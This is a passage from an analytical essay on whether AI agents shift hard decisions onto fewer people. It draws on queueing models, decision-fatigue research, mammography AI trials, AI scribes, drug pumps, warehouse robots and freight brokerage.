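A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3 to 9.9. A margin of two standard deviations above the average now requires staff for 30 requests instead of 16. The average is still 10, so a manager who looked only at the average would not see the need for more staff.

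AI agents are more likely than people to all get stuck on the same case, because many of them are copies of the same model. Ide and Talamàs argue that competition pushes firms towards the best model available, and they cite a survey of around 100 large companies in which 94% used existing general-purpose models and 6% were building their own. Twenty human clerks have different experience, so one of them may know what to do with an odd case, while twenty copies of one agent will probably all fail on it. This does little harm if odd cases turn up one at a time. But a change in the law or a supplier's computer failure can give every agent the same odd case at once, just as a power cut could present a whole fleet of robotaxis with the same problem.

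In the worst case, all ten agents that a person supervises stop at once. If helping each agent takes 3 minutes, the last one waits 27 minutes, and if it takes 6 minutes, the last one waits 54. Pooling supervisors doesn't help, because every other supervisor has ten stopped agents too.

Companies can reduce the number of decisions people have to make by grouping related requests. If a hundred agents have stopped because of the same ambiguous rule, one person can release them all by clarifying it. But that decision carries the stakes of all hundred cases, and someone has to notice the common cause while the requests are still piling up.

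In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods measures the risk of saturation by comparing the capacity a unit has left with the capacity it will need for current and upcoming events. This is a better measure than average utilisation because a team that is busy 60% of the time can still be at high risk if all its agents depend on one supplier. Woods writes that such a team fails when one disturbance sets off others, its responses fall behind events, and it runs out of ways to respond.

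### Do people decide worse when they decide more?

The calculations so far treat people as working equally well all day. Many psychologists have argued that making decisions is tiring and that people start to take shortcuts after making many of them, an effect they call decision fatigue. If they are right, an expert who gets only hard cases should be especially vulnerable to it.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso studied more than 1,000 decisions that eight experienced judges made over 50 days (Columbia Business School, *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking*, 2011). Right after a meal or snack, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour in about 65% of cases. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the next break. The usual interpretation is that tired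 judges chose the safe option of keeping the prisoner in prison.

The timing of breaks could also explain the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals, so a judge who expects a long case may take the break first. The last cases before a break would then be mostly short refusals, even if the judge wasn't tired. Glöckner (2023), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated decisions to test such explanations and concluded that the original study had overestimated the size of the effect. Collins, in *The “effect is too large” heuristic*, notes that when the simulated judges planned their breaks, the effect was about as large as in the original study. Collins also doubts that the cases came up in random order, which the original interpretation requires.

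In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) objects that writers on AI in law cite the hungry judges study to answer worries about biased machines, even though the effect it reports is doubtful.

Other studies have found similar patterns outside the courts. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, more than half of them about healthcare. The largest study it describes used 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many forecasts in a day. But analysts probably issue the most forecasts on days with a lot of company news, when forecasting may be harder.

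A much better test comes from Sweden's telephone advice line, where nurses decide how urgently each caller needs to see someone. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) takes advantage of the practically random order in which calls reach nurses. The researchers explored one set of calls, published their hypotheses and methods, and only then obtained a new set of 231,076 calls to 174 nurses.

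The researchers mainly compared nurses during the afternoon hours when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked about half an hour and taken 4. Both groups were taking calls from the same patients. If the tired nurses were taking shortcuts, they should have chosen their own most common rating more often and given higher urgency ratings to be safe. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks.

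They found no sign of either shortcut. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. Nurses near the end of a shift gave ratings only 0.05 standard deviations higher than nurses who had just started, and the estimate was compatible with zero.

Andersson and colleagues also found that nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 in the morning, 19.3% at around 6 in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. A likelier explanation than decision fatigue is that different patients call at night, when ordinary clinics are closed, but a less careful study could have presented the increase as fatigue.

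The result is reassuring, but it doesn't test how agents would change the nurses' work. The strict comparisons used fewer than 15,000 of the calls, and they measured whether nurses' choices shifted, not whether the choices were correct. The nurses also had software to guide them, a few minutes between most calls, and plenty of easy cases. In almost a third of the calls they rated, they gave the lowest rating and told the caller to wait, and an agent would probably take those calls first.

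Tiredness can matter even if it doesn't change people's decisions. The workers in the Boston Consulting Group survey who reported more decision fatigue were describing how they felt, and Andersson and colleagues don't dispute that such feelings are real or can harm people. But long queues and simultaneous failures give organisations better reasons to worry about concentrating hard decisions than the parole study does, because they would be a problem even for experts who never got tired.

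### Fewer people, better paid

Economists have better data on what happens to pay and jobs when machines take over the easier part of an occupation. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured the expertise a task required by the vocabulary of its description, on the theory that specialised work needs rare words that belong to one field.

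Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite results. Accounting clerks no longer did basic bookkeeping but still solved problems, while inventory clerks lost tasks that had required some training, such as computing prices, and were left with counting and stocking.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
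| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. The same pattern held across occupations generally. When a job lost its easier tasks, its pay rose relative to other jobs and employment fell, and the opposite happened when it lost its harder tasks.

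Autor and Thompson explain this by assuming that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. If only the hard ones are left, fewer people qualify, and those who do can charge more. They acknowledge that employment could also have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping.

This is good for accounting clerks who can do the harder work and bad for those who can't. It suggests that people who keep the hard cases are paid more for them, which people who argue that the burden relocates tend to ignore. But the study doesn't measure how many hard decisions each clerk made or how long each one took. Higher pay also doesn't reduce the number of cases waiting for a decision. If hard cases rise unexpectedly and a company needs more experts, the shortage that raised their pay will make them difficult to find.

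In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply the argument to AI and expect AI to produce both patterns. Claims handlers should become fewer and better paid where agents take the easy claims, but where agents take over the expert judgement, more people will be able to do the job, for less money. Agents don't always start with what people find easy, so an employer can't assume it will end up with a few highly paid specialists.

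### Spare staff, limits and practice

Adding spare staff is the most direct way to shorten waits. In the queueing model, a 20-minute case waits 33 minutes on average for a pool of ten experts who are busy 95% of the time. Adding two experts cuts the wait to about 3 minutes. A single expert who is equally busy would need a second full-time expert to get a similar benefit, which would double the staff, so reserves are proportionally cheapest for organisations that have already pooled their experts.

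The calculation is reliable for ordinary fluctuations, but two extra people won't be enough when a hundred agents fail together. An organisation then needs people who normally do other work and can drop it. Woods argues that every system needs some capacity of this kind, and says the main evidence is case studies of organisations that built it, or lost it and failed. These cases can show how a reserve works, but a manager can't use them to work out how many people to keep in it or how often organisations without one avoid failure.

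Another option is to limit how much each person has to supervise. The formula from robotics gives an upper limit on the number of agents, and the random version shows why the real limit should be lower. If agents run for 27 minutes and need 3 minutes of help, reducing the number each person supervises from 10 to 8 cuts the average wait from 6 minutes to about 4. A limit on cases is harder to apply, because the cases above it still need an answer. If a clinic's nurses take no more than 20 calls a shift and the clinic doesn't hire anyone, the twenty-first caller waits, gives up or deals with the agent alone. A limit works better when the organisation is accepting new work, before anyone depends on it for an answer.

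Organisations can also limit how often agents ask for help. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal control system in which software checks each action against written rules before an agent takes it. The software can allow the action, deny it, forward it or escalate it to the responsible person, and only escalation takes up that person's time. The rules also set an acceptable rate of escalation. If too many requests arrive, the system either narrows what the agent may do or requires a second person's approval.

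These two responses would affect an overloaded team very differently. Narrowing the agent's powers reduces the number of risky actions, although customers may have to wait. Requiring a second approver doubles the number of people who must review each request, just when they have the least time. That might be worth doing for a few very dangerous actions, or to catch reviewers who have stopped checking, but as a general response to too many requests it would make the queue longer. A simple limit on requests would be worse than either, because an agent that had reached it would have to guess instead of asking.

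The proposed system also records how the responsible person decides each escalated case. If that person always approves a certain kind of action, the system can suggest a new rule that allows it, which the person approves once instead of approving each action separately. This could remove hundreds of decisions, but approving the rule is a harder decision, since a mistake in it applies to every case it covers. A rule that limits the size of a sale and the list of permitted customers also would not stop an agent from misleading those customers about the price. Blycha and colleagues have not yet tested the system, and they acknowledge that it can't control how carefully a person considers each request.

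Rotating experts between hard and ordinary cases is partly a remedy for lost skill. If every expert spends a fifth of the week on ordinary cases, the organisation needs 25% more experts to handle the same number of hard ones, which is expensive when experts are scarce. But the ordinary cases can wait or go back to the agent, so these experts are also a reserve for when many agents fail at once. Breaks made no detectable difference in the Swedish results, which give little reason to expect that changing tasks during the day will improve people's judgement.

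Some companies that run large internet services go further and practise on real failures. Woods describes how they accept small failures, even at important times, so that their staff learn to recognise trouble, coordinate and stop it from spreading. Afterwards they study what happened without looking for someone to blame, knowing that the next failure will probably be different.

Organisations also have to develop new experts, and the early signs of how AI affects this are mixed. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on mergers reported that AI had taken over routine document review and given junior lawyers more time for clients and legal analysis. They also cite Beane and Anthony's study of investment banks, in which junior analysts had less and less contact with senior partners because AI was doing the work the two groups used to do together.

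## Evidence from healthcare

Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, and nearly all the screening scans they read are normal. If AI takes the easy scans, these specialists should be left with a harder mix of cases, as the relocation argument implies. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden tested this approach on more than 50,000 women and compared them with as many women whose scans radiologists read in the usual way.

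### How AI decides which scans get two readers

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). They can clear the woman, recall her for more tests, or send a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial changed this. Software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7% of the total. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the flag was obviously a false alarm. It marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were supposed to read the scan before switching the marks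 on.

Transpara only scores images, so it isn't an AI agent. But its scores sort cases much as an agent does when it decides what to hand over to a human.

The trial randomly assigned women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the most important result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If single readers were missing more cancers, this number should rise.

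| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the known cancers, against 73.8% without it. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial had set the largest acceptable increase at 20% in advance, so it showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse by this measure, but it did not show that it was better.

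These results are good for patients, although it isn't clear how good. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, when they were larger, but a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers of the milk ducts, which is reassuring because those are the most likely to be harmless. Each extra diagnosis also gives a woman and her surgeon decisions about treatment, which counts of the radiologists' work don't include.

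### Did the hard decisions increase?

A scan that goes to a consensus meeting usually involves a hard decision, because the radiologists are uncertain, a missed cancer can kill, and a false alarm frightens a healthy woman and may lead to a biopsy. The AI removed nearly half of the readings, but the share of women whose scans went to a consensus meeting barely changed, at 3.8% with AI and 3.7% without. By this measure, the AI did not reduce the number of hard decisions.

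The load per radiologist therefore depends on what the hospital does with the time saved. If it keeps all its radiologists, each attends about as many consensus meetings as before and reads far fewer scans. If it cuts their number in line with the readings, each attends about 1.8 times as many meetings, because there are now 33 for every 1,000 readings instead of 18. The break-even formula in the first section also shows that, with the same volume and *a* equal to zero, the hospital can't let anyone go without raising the load on the rest.

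Most of the other decisions that radiologists now make alone are easy. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists found cancer in about one in 14 scans with a score of 10 and in one in 1,000 of the rest. A radiologist reading alone has no colleague to catch a mistake, but can still ask for a consensus meeting. The number of these meetings stayed steady, which suggests that working alone did not make radiologists much more hesitant.

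The software also gave radiologists the new decision of whether to overrule its warnings. It flagged 655 scans as extremely risky, and radiologists recalled only 39% of those women, so they overruled it about 400 times. Most of these choices may have been simple, since the instructions allowed radiologists to dismiss obvious false alarms. But a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a warning has a harder mistake to explain. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) cites research suggesting that people blame radiologists more for missing something when AI had detected it. Some radiologists now write a justification in their report whenever they disagree with the AI, which takes time.

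Other ways of using the same kind of software create many more decisions. In Britain, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* tested AI as an extra reader that could send a scan back for another look after the human readings. It sent back 1,345 scans, or 12.4%. Radiologists recalled 55 of the women whose scans were sent back and found 11 cancers, so they made about 122 extra decisions for each extra cancer found. About 90% of the extra looks took no longer than an ordinary reading.

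In Denmark, by contrast, AI seems to have reduced both the reading of mammograms and the decisions that follow. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, after the national programme introduced AI, radiologists did a third less reading, recalled about a fifth fewer women and found more cancers. The comparison was between two periods and was not randomised, so some of the improvement may have other causes. But the combination of fewer recalls and more cancers found is consistent with a real fall in the total burden.

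### How much time it saves

Cutting 44% of the readings saves less than 44% of the reading time, because the readings removed are mostly quick ones. In a large German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans the AI had labelled normal, 30 seconds for scans it had left unlabelled, and 99 seconds for scans it flagged as suspicious after a radiologist had judged them normal.

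Reading times for chest X-rays show a similar pattern. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 X-rays in 2021, with an AI's results visible for two months and hidden for another two. Seeing the AI's result cut the average reading time from 13.1 seconds to 10.8 in the easy cases, where the AI found nothing wrong, but made no difference in the difficult ones, where it found an abnormality.

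Reading screening scans is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated that this takes up 9% of the working time of radiologists at Norway's breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers of each scan with AI would therefore free 4.5% of the radiologists' time, or 3.3 full-time jobs nationwide.

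Extra recalls could easily use up that saving. Hovda and colleagues allow a minute for a reading and an hour for a recalled woman's examination, so one extra recall takes as much time as 60 readings. Norway recalls 3.2% of the women it screens. On these figures, the saving disappears if AI raises that rate to about 4.8%.

By the same figures, the 48,444 fewer readings in MASAI saved about 807 hours, and the 83 extra recalls took 83 hours. This saves time overall, but it moves work from reading, which radiologists can do in batches at any time, to appointments with worried patients.

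A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further than MASAI and tested what would happen if no person read the low-risk scans. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), each of 31,301 women had her scan assessed in two ways. Two radiologists read every scan as usual. In parallel, the AI cleared the scans it rated low risk and passed the rest to two radiologists, who read them with its help. The second method cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers.

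It also raised recalls by 14.8%, and the trial did not show that this increase was acceptably small. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate was 4.8% without AI and 5.5% with it. That is about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, compared with about one in MASAI. By the Norwegian figures, the extra recalls would take a third of the hours saved. The increase came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, recalls stayed stable and the workload fell just as much.

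Under the Spanish method, radiologists would read just over a third of the scans, and about one in seven of those would lead to a recall, instead of one in 21.

### Radiologists who read only difficult scans

Parikh and Lexa suggest that reading only complex scans could be stressful, and that the steady stream of normal ones helps radiologists remember what normal anatomy looks like and teach it to trainees. In the United States, many radiologists' pay also depends on a measure of output that doesn't account for the complexity of each case, so a radiologist who reads only complex cases, which take longer, may earn less. These concerns are plausible, but Parikh and Lexa cite no study that measured the stress.

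Studies of AI and burnout are inconclusive. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China for *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*. After adjustment for differences such as age, income and workload, 40.9% of regular AI users had symptoms of burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others. The gap is small, and it may not come from AI. Before the adjustment, the AI users interpreted 131 images a day and the others 100, which suggests that busy departments are more likely to buy AI. Parikh and Lexa describe another Chinese survey with nearly the opposite result, in which radiologists who had used AI for longer were less burnt out. Neither survey separated radiologists who had lost their easy cases to AI from those who used AI on every scan.

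### Demand for radiologists since 2016

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years later, Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, a shortfall expected to reach 40% by 2028, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have gone more than 30 days without a report (*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*).

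Radiologists' workload had already been rising for years. One study cited in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* found that the work of on-call radiologists in an emergency department quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. *Burnout and Associated Risk Factors* cites research in which the number of images per radiologist rose nearly fourfold from 2009 to 2022 while the number of examinations stayed fairly stable, because each scan now contains many more images.

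Better scanners therefore gave radiologists more to interpret, which fits the law of stretched systems. AI can't have caused most of this growth, because it happened before many hospitals used AI. Patients have also grown older, and doctors order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), health policy researcher Eric Christensen says imaging can be "kind of a diagnostic shortcut" for an emergency doctor with no time for a full examination. The shortcut passes a hard decision from the emergency doctor to the radiologist. This happens without AI, but it would be more attractive if AI made reports faster.

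Hinton predicted both what software would be able to do and what would happen to jobs. The software did become good at some of the work. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* assumes that AI could replace about half of the time radiologists spend on mammograms and 40% of the time they spend on plain X-rays, but only 3% for every other kind of scan, a figure it calls speculative. Those other kinds include CT and MRI scans, where the number of images has grown fastest. More capable models may raise that 3%, and the forecast about jobs would then be worth reconsidering.

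Any time that AI frees in screening may also go to other patients. AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, lead author of MASAI's final results, as saying that AI could let radiologists "focus on other clinical tasks" and so might shorten waiting times. This would help patients waiting to find out whether a lump is cancer. But examining patients with symptoms involves more hard decisions per hour than screening healthy women, so each radiologist would face more of them even if nobody lost a job.

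### Do doctors keep the time that AI note-taking saves?

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the note for the medical record. Doctors spend a lot of time writing notes, often in the evening, and the work involves few hard decisions. Researchers have tested scribes in randomised trials and counted how many patients are seen by doctors who use them. Scribes are therefore a good test of whether people keep the time that AI saves.

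*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 238 doctors were randomly given one of two AI scribes or neither. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors given Nabla, one of the two scribes, cut the time they spent on notes by nearly 10% compared with doctors who had no scribe. Both scribes may also have reduced burnout.

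A second trial gave 66 clinicians a scribe in three waves, in random order, and compared those who had one with those still waiting. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that the scribe saved each clinician 30 minutes a day and reduced burnout scores by a clinically meaningful amount. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, which seems to describe the same trial, puts the saving at about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) and adds that professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. Doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement in burnout may reflect their expectation that it would help.

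The best figures on patient visits come from a study of more than 1,800 scribe users at several American organisations. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that scribe users saw half a patient more per week. Those who used the scribe for at least half their visits saw one more patient per week and spent 21 fewer minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled appointments, according to TechTarget.

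If one of these frequent users has 32 hours of appointments a week, the scribe saves her about 85 minutes. If a visit takes half an hour, the extra patient takes up about a third of the time saved, and she keeps the rest. This is a much smaller response than the law of stretched systems predicts. But doctors who choose to use a scribe may differ from those who don't, and a clinic may take a while to change its appointment schedule. If managers shorten the standard appointment from 30 minutes to 28 because notes now take less time, a doctor with 32 hours of appointments will have to see about four or five more patients a week.

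The effect on the burden of hard decisions is small either way. A doctor who sees 70 patients a week and adds one has about 1.4% more hard decisions, and slightly more time for each. She also has to check the AI scribe's draft, and a missing allergy is easy to overlook in a note that reads well. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a Massachusetts health system where a remote human scribe took over some of this checking, finalised the AI's notes and entered them in the record. That saves the doctor more time, but the person who checks the note didn't examine the patient.

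Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the larger study, doubts that the time saved is enough to explain why scribes reduce burnout. Perhaps doctors like looking at the patient instead of the keyboard, or no longer have to remember details until the evening. If so, AI can make a job more bearable without saving much time or removing any decisions. These studies measured how doctors fared and provide little evidence about whether their patients did better.

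### Drafted replies to patients

AI can also draft doctors' replies to patients' messages. Unlike a note, a reply often contains a decision, because the doctor has to judge whether the patient needs to be seen.

A draft saves time only if doctors can use it often enough. Let c be the time it takes to check a draft, w the time it takes to write a reply from scratch, and p the share of drafts that the doctor can send with no real changes. The average time per message is

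c + (1 − p) × w

which is less than w only if p is greater than c / w. If checking takes 30 seconds and writing takes two minutes, the doctor saves time only if more than a quarter of the drafts are usable. At 20%, each message takes six seconds longer than it did without AI.

The drafts are most likely to be usable for routine questions, such as whether to take a tablet with food. Suppose a patient writes that her calf has been sore since a long flight. She may have a strained muscle or a blood clot that could kill her. A draft that recommends rest saves the doctor some typing but leaves the decision as hard as before. It may also make the wrong answer easier to give, since the doctor would have to rewrite a finished reply to ask for a scan.

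AI-drafted replies could also increase the number of messages patients send. If patients start getting full answers within an hour, they have a reason to write more often, and some of the additional messages will describe symptoms that are hard to assess, such as a sore calf.

### Finding growths without the AI

Doctors who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it. This matters for the load on each doctor, because doctors have to manage alone when the software fails or when a patient's case falls outside what it can do.

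A 2025 Polish colonoscopy study is the most often cited evidence of lost skill in medicine. It compared how often doctors found precancerous growths in examinations without AI, before and after their clinics began using AI routinely. Testing doctors without AI is the right approach, since a study of doctors using AI can't show what they would miss without it.

If doctors had lost skill, we would expect a lower detection rate afterwards, but comparing two periods can't show that lost skill was the cause. Once a clinic has AI, the patients whom doctors examine without it may be different, perhaps younger or more urgent. The clinic may also be busier. And not every growth that a doctor misses would have become a cancer. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not for several months, then have all of them examine similar patients without it.

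MASAI came fairly close to such a study by accident. The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups of women, and each rolled a die before every session to decide whether to read with AI. If using AI had weakened their skills, they should have found fewer cancers without it as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that, in the interim results, they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 40,000 or so women screened without AI. The final totals imply about 4.6 per 1,000 among the remaining 13,000. That is only about six fewer cancers than the earlier rate would predict, which could easily be chance.

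The die may also have protected their skills, because it meant they practised without AI in about half of their sessions. A hospital that uses AI for every scan gives its radiologists no such practice. Rolling a die to decide when to use AI would be a simple way to preserve it, but the radiologists would lose part of the time the AI saves.

### A pump that adds decisions and a pump that removes them

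Two drug pumps show how differently automation can affect the same kind of decision. One is a computerised infusion pump that anaesthetists used during heart surgery in the 1990s, and the other is the automated insulin pump that many people with diabetes wear today.

Cook and Woods describe four incidents with the infusion pump at one hospital. In the first, a patient's blood pressure was rising, so the anaesthetist started a pump that the team had set up earlier with a drug to lower it. The pump sounded an alarm indicating that no drug was flowing. An anaesthesiologist noticed that all the valves between the pumps and the patient were closed, and opened them. By then the pressure had come down, so nobody restarted the pump.

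But the team had assembled the pump wrongly, and the drug ran freely through the open valves into the patient. The patient's blood pressure kept falling, so the team gave other drugs to raise it and checked the row of pumps, where the display still showed that this one wasn't running. They switched it off anyway, but that cut only the power, and the drug kept flowing. The foil that protected the bag from light also hid how much of the drug was left. The team found out what had happened only when they noticed the bag was empty.

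None of the four patients suffered lasting harm. But in each incident, the team had to work out under great time pressure why a patient was reacting so strangely, while the pump responsible gave them false information. The pump made it easier to deliver a precise dose in routine use, but much harder to understand what was happening when something went wrong. Cook and Woods don't report how many operations went smoothly, so we can't tell whether the pump increased the total burden, but it clearly created hard decisions that a simpler device would not have.

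At first, the manufacturer and the senior doctors blamed the operator. A week later, a senior anaesthesiologist had a similar incident, in which the pump delivered the drug while its screen was blank. Doctors then began to blame the pump and report more problems with it. The researchers redesigned its controls so that users could compare what the pump was doing with what they had set it to do, see how this changed over time, and stop the flow directly.

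People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. Without automation, they have to decide several times a day, and sometimes at night, how much to inject. Too much can make them unconscious, while too little over many years can damage their eyes and kidneys. They never know exactly how their bodies will respond to a meal or a run. These decisions are hard, although people make them so often that they may feel routine.

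An automated insulin system measures glucose about every five minutes through a sensor under the skin, and a program adjusts the pump up to 288 times a day, more than any person could by hand. With many systems, people with diabetes still have to enter their meals, but they can usually sleep through the night without making any treatment decisions. Randomised trials have repeatedly found that people who use these systems spend more of the day with their glucose in the recommended range.

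The insulin system works better mainly because it measures the patient's glucose, which is what it controls, and uses those readings to correct its own mistakes. The operating-room pump did not measure the patient's blood pressure and sometimes misreported its own flow, so the anaesthetist had to put the information together.

The relief also lasts because nobody else can take it away. In the first section's formula, the number of people who decide is one both before and after, so no manager can cut the staff. The volume also stays almost the same because she has only one body to manage, though she may choose to use some of her new freedom to eat or exercise less predictably. Since she is the only person deciding, her total burden equals the load per person, and both fall.

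Some difficult decisions remain. If the tube under her skin becomes blocked, insulin stops reaching her even though the pump keeps running. Her glucose rises, and she has to decide whether to wait, replace the tube or inject insulin by hand. If she guesses wrongly, she may inject too much, and her glucose may fall dangerously low a few hours later. She faces this decision much less often than the old ones, but she may have had little recent practice with a syringe.

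### Who gets the exceptions

AI systems that act without a clinician's approval are the closest medical equivalent to the agents described in the first section. Their effect on the burden of hard decisions depends heavily on who gets the cases they can't settle.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that British hospitals let AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The doctor who ordered the X-ray could still ask for a radiologist to review it. Radiologists would have fewer X-rays to report, and patients could get results in minutes instead of weeks.

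AI may reduce radiologists' workload only modestly. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* found that AI could safely identify about half of the normal X-rays. But only 29% of the X-rays in that study were normal, so radiologists would have about 15% fewer to report. They would still have to report all the abnormal ones and the harder half of the normal ones.

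The proposal would also give the ordering doctor a new decision. Suppose a family doctor has a patient who has been coughing up blood, and the AI reports that the X-ray is normal. The doctor must decide whether to trust the report or ask a radiologist to check it, and is less qualified than a radiologist to make that choice. If most family doctors ask for a review whenever they feel uneasy, many of the X-rays go back to radiologists. If they rarely ask, radiologists have less work, but some patients wait longer for a diagnosis. A hospital that measured only its radiologists' workload would prefer the second outcome.

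Suppose a clinic renews 200 repeat prescriptions for blood pressure tablets each week, and ten of the patients have a problem, such as dizziness or an overdue kidney test. An agent could renew the other 190 and pass those ten to a doctor. If the doctor knows the patients, she no longer has to do the dull renewals and still decides the difficult cases. If a company runs the service and sends the exceptions to a doctor on contract, that doctor may get ten difficult cases from each of twenty clinics, all involving patients she doesn't know. She would then face 200 hard decisions a week instead of ten, even though the agent does the same work in both arrangements.

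## Evidence from logistics and transport

Robotaxi companies already employ people in roughly the position of the hypothetical contract doctor who gets the exceptions from twenty clinics. A few dozen remote assistants answer queries sent by thousands of driverless cars. Freight brokers and warehouses have also automated routine work on a large scale, although most of the work automated in warehouses was physical.

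### Warehouse robots

In traditional Amazon warehouses, workers walk between the shelves to collect the items in each order, while in robotic ones, machines do most of the walking and heavy lifting. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) found 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic warehouses but 77% more minor ones. The data came from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The study counted injuries as severe if they caused workers to miss work, as with a broken bone. Minor injuries, such as strains from repeated movements, often led to lighter duties instead.

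Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in minor injuries to a faster pace of work. Minor injuries rose most in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), workers at robotic warehouses described the work as less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items as workers at traditional warehouses.

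Pick rates can rise without people moving faster. Suppose a worker walks for 20 seconds to reach each item and takes 10 seconds to pick it, so she makes 120 picks an hour. If a robot brings the shelf to her, she can make 360 picks an hour without moving her hands any faster, but her arms no longer rest while she walks. An agent that takes all the easy cases has a similar effect on the person who gets the hard ones.

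Other figures conflict on whether robots make warehouses safer. OnLabor cites a union coalition's report that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its other sites. Amazon says its robotic sites had lower injury rates in 2022, but the Senate HELP Committee accused the company in a report of manipulating its injury data. Raw rates don't account for other differences between sites, and the coalition may also have counted injuries that led to lighter duties as serious. With 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones, the total rises if minor injuries make up more than about a third of injuries at a traditional warehouse, and it rises by 54% if they make up about 80%.

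The study supports the law of stretched systems, because Amazon used much of the time that robots saved to have each worker pick more items. It provides almost no evidence about judgement, because pickers make few hard decisions with or without robots. They have to find the next item on a list, and *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes how Amazon measures their pace through handheld devices and compares it with set targets.

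### A freight broker with thirty agents

C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, finds trucks for companies with goods to move. It handles 37 million shipments a year, according to Rallies' *C.H. Robinson’s Lean AI Boosts Productivity 40%*. It has deployed more than 30 AI agents that read customers' emails, set appointments, classify freight and track shipments (Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie’s C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI*). Nearly all the figures on these agents' results come from the company's executives.

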